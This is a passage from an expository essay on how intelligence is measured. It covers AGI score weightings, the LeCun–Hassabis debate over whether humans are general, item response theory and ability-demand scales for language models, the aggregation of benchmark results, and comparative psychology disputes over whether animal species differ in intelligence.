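| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
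| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model could remember what a user had told it the day before, so both score zero for storing memories. As of August 2026, the definition's website still listed only these two models, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights to reward breadth, and say other weightings could be reasonable. We can use their table to recalculate the totals with different weights.

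| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains 10% | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20% each, the rest 5.7% each | 41 | 74 |
| The three memory domains 20% each, the rest 5.7% each | 24 | 44 |
| Storing memories 40%, the rest 6.7% each | 18 | 38 |

GPT-5's total can therefore range from 38 to 74 without any change in the model, and could range from 0 to 100 if we allowed all the weight to go to one domain. But no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores higher in seven domains and ties in the other three.

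Weights matter more when each system has its own strengths. With equal weights, a hypothetical system that scores 6 out of 10 in every domain beats GPT-5 by 60 to 57. If we double the combined weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics from 30% to 60%, GPT-5 wins by 74 to 60. The ranking changes when those three domains receive more than about 35% of the weight.

Equal weighting also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes Kevin McGrew's 2009 version of the theory, which has 16 broad abilities and treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one. If we merge storage and retrieval into one domain and weight the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57 to 61.

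Hendrycks and colleagues left out McGrew's physical abilities because they want to measure minds rather than bodies. If we add smell, touch, bodily awareness, motor speed and motor skill as five more domains and give GPT-5 zero for each, its total falls to 38. Their list does include hearing, so a deaf professor would lose most of the points for that domain.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the theory independently of any claim about AI, but the people who applied it to AI chose the weights and adapted the tests. The theory's good record with humans can't justify those later choices. The top score is also harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 means mastery of everything they test, and that a college degree isn't enough to reach it.

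### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding up points lets a system offset complete failure in one domain with success in others, so a system that cannot store memories could still score 90 points. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) tries combining the scores in ways that penalise unevenness. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and it gives GPT-5 only 16%.

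That number depends heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. If one score is zero, the product is zero, however good the others are. To avoid this, he replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score. If he had used one hundredth instead, GPT-5 would have got about 39%, more than double the result, though hardly anyone would notice the difference between those two levels of memory in practice.

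His preferred measure averages over methods ranging from ordinary addition to ones much stricter than the geometric mean, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He notes that these figures are close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning tests. This is weak support, since a few similar percentages on different tests could easily be a coincidence. He is right that some failures make other abilities much less useful, but how much less depends on the job. For example, forgetting every client overnight would not stop a translator from translating a letter, but it would make a family doctor dangerous.

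### A human baseline for 2026

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues presented a new Google DeepMind framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They object that earlier measures cover too little of human cognition and lack good comparisons with human results. Shane Legg is again a co-author. Like Hendrycks's list, theirs has ten items, but the items differ. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

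They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each ability, they would then report the percentage of people that the system outperforms. *Levels of AGI* instead compares systems with skilled adults. A system that solves legal problems better than most adults in the broader sample may still be worse than most lawyers.

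Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but the people it matches may differ from one ability to the next. If the abilities were independent, only about one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all ten, and equally few would be above it on all ten. People who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, so the actual shares will be larger, but still well below half. A system that beat the median on every ability would therefore have a more even profile across the abilities than most people do.

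The framework came with profiles of three hypothetical systems but no scores for real ones. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Google DeepMind competition to create such tests.

### The dispute over whether humans are general

All these versions treat human abilities as broad, but the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks this breadth is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he argued on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, even though human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, he says people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many possible sequences of moves.

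Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he said the brain is approximately a Turing machine, and such a system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

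LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

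They also call the usual view circular, because it defines generality by what humans can do and then uses humans as the model of generality. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. They conclude that he is not "objectively good at chess" but good only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play much better.

The example shows that "good at chess" needs a reference group, just as "tall" does. Carlsen's strength is still a matter of fact, since he beats nearly every other human and loses to the best programs. Adding computers to the ranking moves him down but doesn't change his position relative to other people.

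By a different criterion, such as Chollet's, Carlsen might rank above some of the programs that beat him. A program that learns chess by playing against itself may need millions of games, more than anyone could play in a lifetime. The ranking would still depend on how one counts the knowledge that each started with.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify their list by saying that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". The charge of circularity is fair here, because if "general" means "as broad as a human", the statement is true by definition and can't justify anything. But people can use a human scale without believing that statement, just as a ruler marked in feet is useful even though a foot is an arbitrary length. Chollet describes humans as highly specialised and still recommends measuring machines against them.

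### What is verbal and what is not

Part of the dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis uses it for what a system could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun uses it for what a system can do with the resources it has. Human intelligence may be general only in the first sense. Chen describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with a similar confusion over "probability". Carnap found that some people meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He thought we should ask which definition is more satisfactory for a given purpose, since neither is simply true or false.

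Hassabis's sense of "general" is not very helpful for comparing minds. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, and so would a patient clerk following written instructions with unlimited paper. If all of them are general in this sense, we can't use generality to rank them.

Hassabis's factual claim about learning is too strong if we take it literally. A clerk can follow a program without being able to discover it. Suppose a learning program predicts each digit in a series of zeros and ones, and finishes every prediction. We can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting series is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong, however much time and data it has. So no single program of this kind can learn every computable pattern. Hassabis could reply that he meant only patterns that don't depend on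 the learner in this way, which would be a more modest claim.

The two sides also disagree about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to beat a generalist when resources are limited, so they argue that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which was built only to predict the shapes of proteins, as an example. They also acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, and that a broad system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts. Settling this disagreement requires experiments that give both kinds of system equal resources, not a new definition of "general".

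Finally, they disagree about what researchers should aim for. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's measure, but they reject his view that human intelligence should be the standard for progress.

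Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced in three words that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Nobody could check whether Huang was right without knowing which tasks and which people he had in mind.

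### The tasks that nobody wants done

LeCun is right that humans can handle only a tiny share of all possible functions. A rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of 30 yes-or-no inputs has to cover about 1.07 billion combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1.07 billion such rules. A system with a billion bits of memory has at most 2 to the power of one billion states, so it can represent fewer than one in 2 to the power of 73 million of the rules. Each additional input doubles the memory needed to represent all the rules.

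But this is true of every finite system, including the computers that beat Carlsen, so it doesn't make humans unusually narrow. Nearly all of these rules also have no pattern, so a system can get their answers right only by storing them. Measuring breadth as a share of all functions weights them all equally, and under that weighting no way of learning is better than any other. Failing to learn a rule that nobody has a use for isn't a weakness, just as it isn't a weakness in a tick that it can't see colours.

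LeCun has a better argument, because people care a great deal about some tasks outside the human range. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody can predict a complicated protein's shape by thought alone, yet both results are valuable. A test restricted to human abilities would give a system no credit for such work. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish four scopes for a definition of AGI: everything, everything important, everything humans can do, and everything important that humans can do.

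OpenAI's charter defines AGI in the last of these ways, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues list this definition twice in a table. They credit it to Morris and colleagues in one row, where they fault it for not being truly general, and to OpenAI in the other, where they fault it for being impossible to assess.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition covers tasks outside the human range only if those tasks have utility. They leave open what utility means, but mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities. These two standards would give different weights to, for example, comforting a dying patient and choosing which advertisement to show. They say the choice hardly affects their argument for specialisation, but it would affect almost any comparison between two systems that learn different things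 quickly.

People's interests also change. Before computers, hardly anyone needed to find the factors of a 300-digit number, but the security of many online payments now depends on this being hard. Other animals have their own needs too. A bat needs echolocation whether or not people have a use for it, so a score based on human interests can't measure how well a bat's mind serves the bat.

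## Ability profiles in place of a single ranking

To describe a bat's mind and a person's in the same terms, we would need to say what each can do, including tasks that people don't want done. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has done the most to develop a method for this. In his view, a mind has several abilities, and we should measure each by the difficulty of the tasks that mind can manage.

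A high jumper who clears 80% of her jumps at one meeting and 30% at the next may be just as good at both, if the bar was higher the second time. The height she clears about half the time, say 1.70 m, describes her better than either percentage and helps predict how she will do at other heights. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 are more like the percentages, since harder questions would have lowered them.

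Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, facing a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail, because its second ability is at level 2 and the task demands 4. Adding up the levels would suggest the opposite, since the system's total is 9 and the task's is only 5.

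Total scores can be more informative about people than about programs, because people's abilities tend to go together. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, cite a small program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. A person with those scores could almost certainly follow a conversation or plan a journey, but the scores are no reason to expect that the program could.

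### Item response theory

Item response theory is a way of estimating people's abilities from their answers to test questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A pupil with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1) is 0.73. On a question with a difficulty of 3, the same pupil has a 12% chance, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^2) is 0.12.

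We can also calculate ability from a score, using θ = *b* + ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). Suppose Mira gets 88% on an exam whose questions all have a difficulty of −1, while Tom gets 50% on one whose questions all have a difficulty of 2. Mira's ability is −1 + 2, or 1, and Tom's is 2 + 0, or 2. Tom therefore has the higher ability, despite his lower mark. The formula predicts that he would get 95% on Mira's exam and that she would get 27% on his.

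This is why the theory should make it possible to measure a subject's ability independently of the test. A percentage score depends on which questions the examiner chose, but if the formula is right, any set of questions should give about the same estimate of θ. Tom's odds of success are also 2.7 times Mira's on every question, easy or hard.

The formula achieves this by assuming that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Whoever has the higher θ then has the better chance on every question, so the model rules out rank reversals from the start. The scale also has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Researchers normally estimate the difficulties from a particular group's answers, so the scale can shift when the group changes.

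### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, tried to avoid this dependence on a group by rating each question's demands on 18 scales, separately from the models' answers. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, someone who gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. The researchers use a separate figure to account for lucky guesses.

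Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three examples for every level. The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Five of the paper's authors also rated samples of the questions and discussed their larger disagreements. The agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. People who know the scales can therefore apply them consistently, though outsiders might find it harder.

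Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues used only the questions that placed no higher demand on any other scale. They calculated the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted a curve similar to the one in item response theory. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the examiners had repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. The ability score therefore doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level, though it could still change if new questions with the same rating were harder for some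 reason the scales don't measure.

The strongest models have some abilities above 5, a range in which the battery does not rate questions more finely. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that no model would succeed at level 20, an assumption that has half the total weight in fitting the curve.

The ranking of models can change from one ability to another. The largest models score highest on knowledge, while smaller models trained to reason step by step can outscore them on reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning also seemed to help with understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

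### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, which used a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They compared these predictors with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text and with a simpler method based on the question's words. The table gives the chance that each method assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, as would using the model's average accuracy for every question.

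| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they increasingly outperform it as the questions become less familiar. Even so, their predictions are worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, their predictive score falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Much more powerful models have appeared since the study.

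These results are better evidence for rating demands than for the existence of 18 separate abilities. The predictors used the demand ratings and the model's past results, not its ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the scales, later wrote that the initial choice of abilities is not very important if researchers test how well those abilities predict success and keep the most relevant ones. Someone could therefore accept the method and still think that a mind has more or fewer than 18 abilities.

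### What a single number adds and leaves out

The research organisation Epoch AI uses item response theory to place AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models that took different tests. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a medium one, while a new model scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one. Both average 50%, but if the three tests have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, the old model's ability is 1 and the new one's is 3. This helps track progress over several years, because developers stop using old tests once most models get nearly everything right.

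But models with the same total score can have very different strengths. Suppose P has an ability of 5 in mathematics and 1 in social understanding, while Q has 3 in both. Half the questions on a test need level 3 mathematics, and the other half need level 3 social understanding. P gets 88% of the first half and 12% of the second, while Q gets 50% of each. Both score 50% overall, even though a tax office should choose P and a telephone helpline should choose Q.

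The more closely models' abilities correlate, the less a total score leaves out. Researchers have tried to measure this with factor analysis and similar methods, which look for a few underlying abilities that explain differences in test results. According to the ADeLe Team, one study of language models found a single underlying ability, an analysis by Epoch found two, and another study found three.

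The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changes in the models available and to the narrow range of tests. Factor analysis detects an ability only if it varies within the group. In a class where every pupil reads fluently, reading won't explain any of the differences in marks, even though every exam requires it. The team similarly objects that a model's position on Epoch's index depends on the other models and benchmarks included. These criticisms come from a group promoting a rival method. They are a good reason not to choose a system for a particular job by its index score alone, but the index may still correctly show that models as a whole are improving.

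### Combining the results of many tests

Anyone who has to choose one system must eventually combine its results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns benchmarks that use only each model's rank on each task, and shows that no such benchmark with at least three tasks and three models can meet all of these conditions:

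- No single task settles every comparison.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, not on which other models take part.
- The method works for every possible pattern of ranks.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a fourth model, N, joins K, L and M.

| Number of tasks | Order without N | Order with N |
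|---|---|---|
| 4 | K, L, M | K, L, N, M |
| 3 | L, M, K | L, N, M, K |
| 2 | M, K, L | M, K, L, N |

Some benchmarks rank models by how often each one beats another. Without N, K and L tie with 10 wins each, and M has 7. When N joins, L has 19 wins and K has 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17, which gives the same order). L now ranks above K, although neither has changed and their order is the same on every task. Deciding each pair by majority vote avoids this problem, but then K, L and M each lose to one of the other two, because K beats L on six tasks, L beats M on seven, and M beats K on five.

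The theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, but their rankings depend on how much the scores vary from task to task. Zhang and Hardt show this by imagining replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. On average, this shrinks all the differences between models on that task by the same proportion, without changing the models' order. It affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They searched for the mixture of random answers that would change each ranking most.

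| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

These are worst cases, with almost all the answers replaced in some tasks. When at least half of every answer key had to stay correct, Zhang and Hardt could reverse only 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM. But weights still matter more when the models' rankings differ more from task to task, so a benchmark that covers many different abilities will tend to have a less stable ranking.

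Ability profiles still require weights, but they can help people choose them. An employer can rate the tasks in a particular job, estimate each system's chance of success on them, and give more weight to the tasks that come up most often or matter most.

### When the order of difficulty changes

Item response theory assumes that if one question is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everyone. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, can find questions for which this assumption fails, a problem they call differential item functioning.

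Suppose a mathematics test asks English and American pupils to calculate a cricketer's batting average. If more English pupils get it right, they might know more about cricket or they might be better at mathematics. To find out which, researchers compare pupils who have similar scores on the rest of the test. Say 60% of the English pupils and 40% of the Americans with middling scores answer correctly, as do 80% and 64% of those with high scores. At both levels, the odds of success are 2.25 times as high for the English pupils. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so the question is 0.81 units harder on the log-odds scale for Americans of the same ability.

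The method works only if most of the other questions are equally hard for both groups. If every question were about cricket, the American pupils would score lower on all of them. Researchers would then match them with English pupils who were worse at mathematics, and no single question would stand out.

People and machines can differ far more than this. Suppose that, for people, multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head has a difficulty of 5 and recognising a joke has a difficulty of 0. A program gets 99% of the multiplications right and recognises 12% of the jokes. The formula gives the program an ability of 9.6 based on the multiplications and −2 based on the jokes. Any single number between these would predict both results badly.

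A supporter of ability profiles can reply that multiplication and jokes require different abilities, and that tasks need a common order of difficulty only within each ability. This is reasonable, but if the program turned out to be bad at multiplying six-digit numbers, someone could invent a separate ability for that too. If supporters could do this for every unexpected result, no result would count against the view.

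The best protection is to fix the scales before predicting new results, as Zhou and colleagues did. The models generally succeeded less often as the demands rose, which suggests that tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for language models too. Success fell steeply as demands on attention rose, but gradually for knowledge of social science, where the ratings were worst at separating success from failure. Because language models learn from human writing, they may share our difficulties more often than other machines would. The scales so far cover only tasks in text, so we can infer little from these results about robots or other animals.

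### Whether the scales are still human

Zhou and colleagues used people to set their levels, although the profile view was meant to avoid making humans the standard. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

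They don't always seem to follow the rule. In one of their examples, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. They suggest that asking where Sally will look for the marble may be a level 4 question for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds can answer it.

The rule also can't be extended very far. At level 11, only one person in 10 billion would succeed, and fewer than 10 billion people are alive. The rule therefore can't distinguish between two tasks that no human can do, even if one is much harder. Zhou and colleagues plan to add higher levels, and at some point they will need another way to define them.

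Defenders of the scales can reply that a scale's origin doesn't determine what it can measure. People chose the levels, but a model's success at each level is a fact about the model, and estimating its ability doesn't require results from any other model or person. The ratings also help predict which questions a language model will get wrong, which they wouldn't do if they reflected only human habits. This is a good defence of using the scales for language models, but it would be weaker for a bat, whose most important abilities the scales may not cover.

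*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including the steps spent trying out and checking possible solutions. This definition doesn't depend on any group of subjects. In base 2, a task that takes about 1,000 steps to solve has a difficulty of about 10, and one that takes about a million has a difficulty of about 20. An examiner still has to decide how good a solution must be to count as acceptable.

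His main example is choosing the smaller of two quantities. Researchers have tested the ability to compare quantities in animals of many species, including a dolphin called Talon in Florida and a sea lion called Ana in Valencia. In principle, we could calculate the difficulty of such a task without knowing how any animal did. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier test of this kind, in which people continue series of letters and the difficulty of each series is calculated from the program that generates it.

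This removes the human reference but brings back some of the problems of universal intelligence. The number of steps depends on the computer and its programming language, and for most everyday tasks nobody knows how to calculate it. It also may not match how difficult a particular animal finds a task. Many animals choose the larger amount of food without any training, because their ancestors faced the same choice many times. Hernández-Orallo counts evolution as search too, so such a task can be difficult by his definition even though the animal itself hardly has to search.

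## Whether animal species can be ranked by intelligence

Even if an examiner could calculate how difficult a task is, an animal might fail it for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A goldfish that ignores a feeding lever may be slow to learn, or it may not be hungry. Psychologists disagree about how many of the apparent differences between species can be explained by factors such as hunger.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

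In 1982 the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed the experiments on learning in vertebrates and concluded that none had shown a difference in intellect between non-human species. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) proposed that researchers therefore accept the null hypothesis that there are no such differences, which would make a frog as intelligent as a monkey. He made an exception for humans, who can solve a much wider range of problems. He thought humans have the same general intelligence as other vertebrates, plus an inborn capacity for language.

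The hypothesis is compatible with large differences in performance between species, because performance also depends on auxiliary factors, which animal researchers call contextual variables. An auxiliary factor is anything outside the competence under test that raises or lowers performance. One species may see the test objects more clearly, want the food more, or have hands where another has wings. Macphail argued that researchers should rule out these differences first, because they obviously exist, whereas differences in intellect are in dispute.

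Macphail also gave no weight to abilities that serve a single purpose. If a songbird and a bird that doesn't sing did equally well on every laboratory task, he would call them equally intelligent, even though only one of them can learn songs. He reasoned that our idea of intelligence comes from humans, whose intelligence applies to an enormous range of problems.

He suggested that very different animals might share one general ability because they all need to know what causes what, and forming associations between events is a good way to find out. This is close to Schurz and Hertwig's argument that almost everyone needs to predict. But species that share a need don't necessarily meet it equally well. For example, hares and tortoises both need to move around, but hares are faster.

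Other researchers were mostly hostile. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two critics called the hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". H. B. Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, objected that Macphail could claim only that nobody had demonstrated a difference. He proposed measuring how efficiently an animal detects an association by comparing the number of examples it needs with the smallest number that could in theory establish the association equally reliably. If ten examples are enough in theory and a rat needs 40, its efficiency is 25%. Barlow added that the range of associations an animal can detect matters at least as much and is harder to measure.

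### Varying hunger, rewards and senses

The American psychologist M. E. Bitterman believed that some species learn in different ways. His paper *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975) describes an experiment in which choosing red brought food on a random 70% of trials and green brought it on the rest. Goldfish came to choose red about 70% of the time. Rhesus monkeys and rats tended to choose it nearly always, which is the better policy. An animal that always chooses red makes the right first choice on 70% of trials, while one that matches its choices to the rewards does so on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

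The goldfish may have performed differently from the rats only because they were less hungry. Researchers cannot make the two species equally hungry, because there is no common scale of hunger. Bitterman proposed testing each species at several levels of hunger to see whether the difference in performance ever disappears, a method he called systematic variation.

Rats that receive food on only half of their training trials usually keep trying for longer once the food stops than rats that received it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite, whether they were moderately hungry or much hungrier. Hunger is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the fish and the rats. To rule out other explanations, researchers would still have to vary the type of food, the effort required and what the animals had to see, both separately and in combination. Five factors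 at three levels each make 243 combinations, so researchers test only a sample.

Comparisons based on a sample can be misleading. Rats that had run for 256 food pellets slowed down when the reward suddenly fell to 16, and ended up running more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms kept up their speed when the reward fell to four. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, and that fish do not.

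Macphail reports that later findings undermined both sides of this contrast. Rats in a runway don't slow down in this way when the reward changes from strong to weak sugar water, and very young rats slow down clearly when the reward is milk but only marginally when it is pellets. Bitterman himself then found that goldfish can learn to associate one stimulus with another. Some goldfish first saw, for example, a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green. Next they learned that plain red brought food and plain green did not. When they then had to choose between the two lines, they learned faster if the correct one was the line they had seen on red.

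Macphail infers that goldfish should be able to form expectations, as rats do. The experiment with the lines partly supports this, but linking a line with a colour is not the same as expecting 40 worms. Bitterman retreated to the narrower claim that remembered rewards don't control what fish do, which the experiment does not settle.

### How pigeons caught up with monkeys

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) follows a similar dispute about whether animals understand sameness. In the test, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose the matching item from a pair. It could learn the right answers by rote, so researchers then test it with new items. Monkeys did well with the new items, but pigeons at first did badly.

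After two changes to the training, pigeons' results were indistinguishable from those of monkeys. Some researchers made the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which encouraged the birds to treat it as separate from the other two items. Others increased the number of training items from two to three. With two items there are only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, but with three there are twelve. Both species did well when the new items were a colour and a shape, and badly when they were two shapes.

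Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that species don't differ in kind, but they think species differ in how carefully researchers must adjust the conditions before an ability shows up. By this criterion monkeys rank above pigeons, because they succeeded after a single response to the sample and with only two training items. The criterion is sensible, since a pigeon outside the laboratory seldom has to look at something 20 times before acting. But the number of adjustments depends on where the researchers start. If they had first perfected the task with pigeons, monkeys might have needed more adjustments.

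### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

*Macphail (1987) Revisited* is sympathetic to Macphail but concedes that it may be impossible to prove him wrong, because nobody can be sure that every condition, such as the type of food, suited the species that failed.

Macphail has sometimes been right to explain away an apparent difference between species. In 1981 researchers reported that pigeons were much worse than rats at remembering which arms of a maze they had already emptied of food, and suggested that pigeons had a poor memory for such events. Macphail thought the experimental conditions were probably responsible. In 1985 other researchers made small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the original study. His hypothesis isn't empty, since it can lead to successful predictions, but it doesn't specify how long a difference must persist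 before it counts as evidence against the hypothesis.

Roger Thomas, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, proposed a way to compare species' learning abilities in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* (1987). He arranged learning in eight levels, from getting used to a repeated stimulus to using rules of the form "if and only if". Researchers keep the same objects, movements and rewards from one level to the next, so poor eyesight or a lack of hunger can't explain why an animal passes one level and fails the next.

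Thomas tested rats on 300 odd-one-out problems, with five trials per problem. The rats soon did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, so they could tell the objects apart and wanted the reward. But they never did better than chance on the first trial, which suggests that they were learning which object was rewarded and had no concept of oddity. A journal rejected the study, and both a reviewer and the editor mentioned its negative result. If journals prefer to publish studies in which animals succeed, the published record will make species look more alike than they are.

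Pigeons show why Thomas's method isn't decisive. They also passed the easier level, matching familiar items, and failed with new ones. They could see well enough and were hungry enough, but they still needed the 20 pecks and the third training item to match new ones. Delius similarly reports in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis* that pigeons can apply a concept of sameness or oddity when conditions are favourable, and Thomas accepted one of his group's studies as an exception. An animal can therefore fail the harder level because its training taught it something other than the concept being tested.

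There is also a logical objection to treating equality as the starting point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains, researchers give priority to the null hypothesis in a statistical test because they can calculate how much variation to expect from other causes. They have no such calculation for a broad theory about animal minds, so the theory needs independent support. Two coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time will often give similar results after ten tosses each, but this is no reason to believe the coins are the same. Macphail admitted that there was far too little evidence to adopt his hypothesis with confidence.

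Comparing how each species performs on two related tasks gives better evidence against the hypothesis that intelligence does not vary between species. In one such comparison, animals sort striped discs into two groups, either by the width of the stripes alone or by a combination of width and tilt. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?*, monkeys and other primates learn faster when only one feature matters, because they can attend to it and ignore the rest, while pigeons learn no faster. Weak eyesight or an unappealing reward should slow pigeons on both tasks, so neither probably explains this difference. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, also conclude from recent studies of birds that intelligence varies between species and that some animals do more than form associations.

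### Birds that store food

Macphail's hypothesis implies that general learning abilities did not evolve to suit particular ways of life. The best-known evidence against this comes from members of the crow family that bury seeds and dig them up later. Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays depend heavily on buried pine seeds in winter, more than scrub jays and Mexican jays do. In a room-sized maze, the nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned faster and became more accurate than the other two species.

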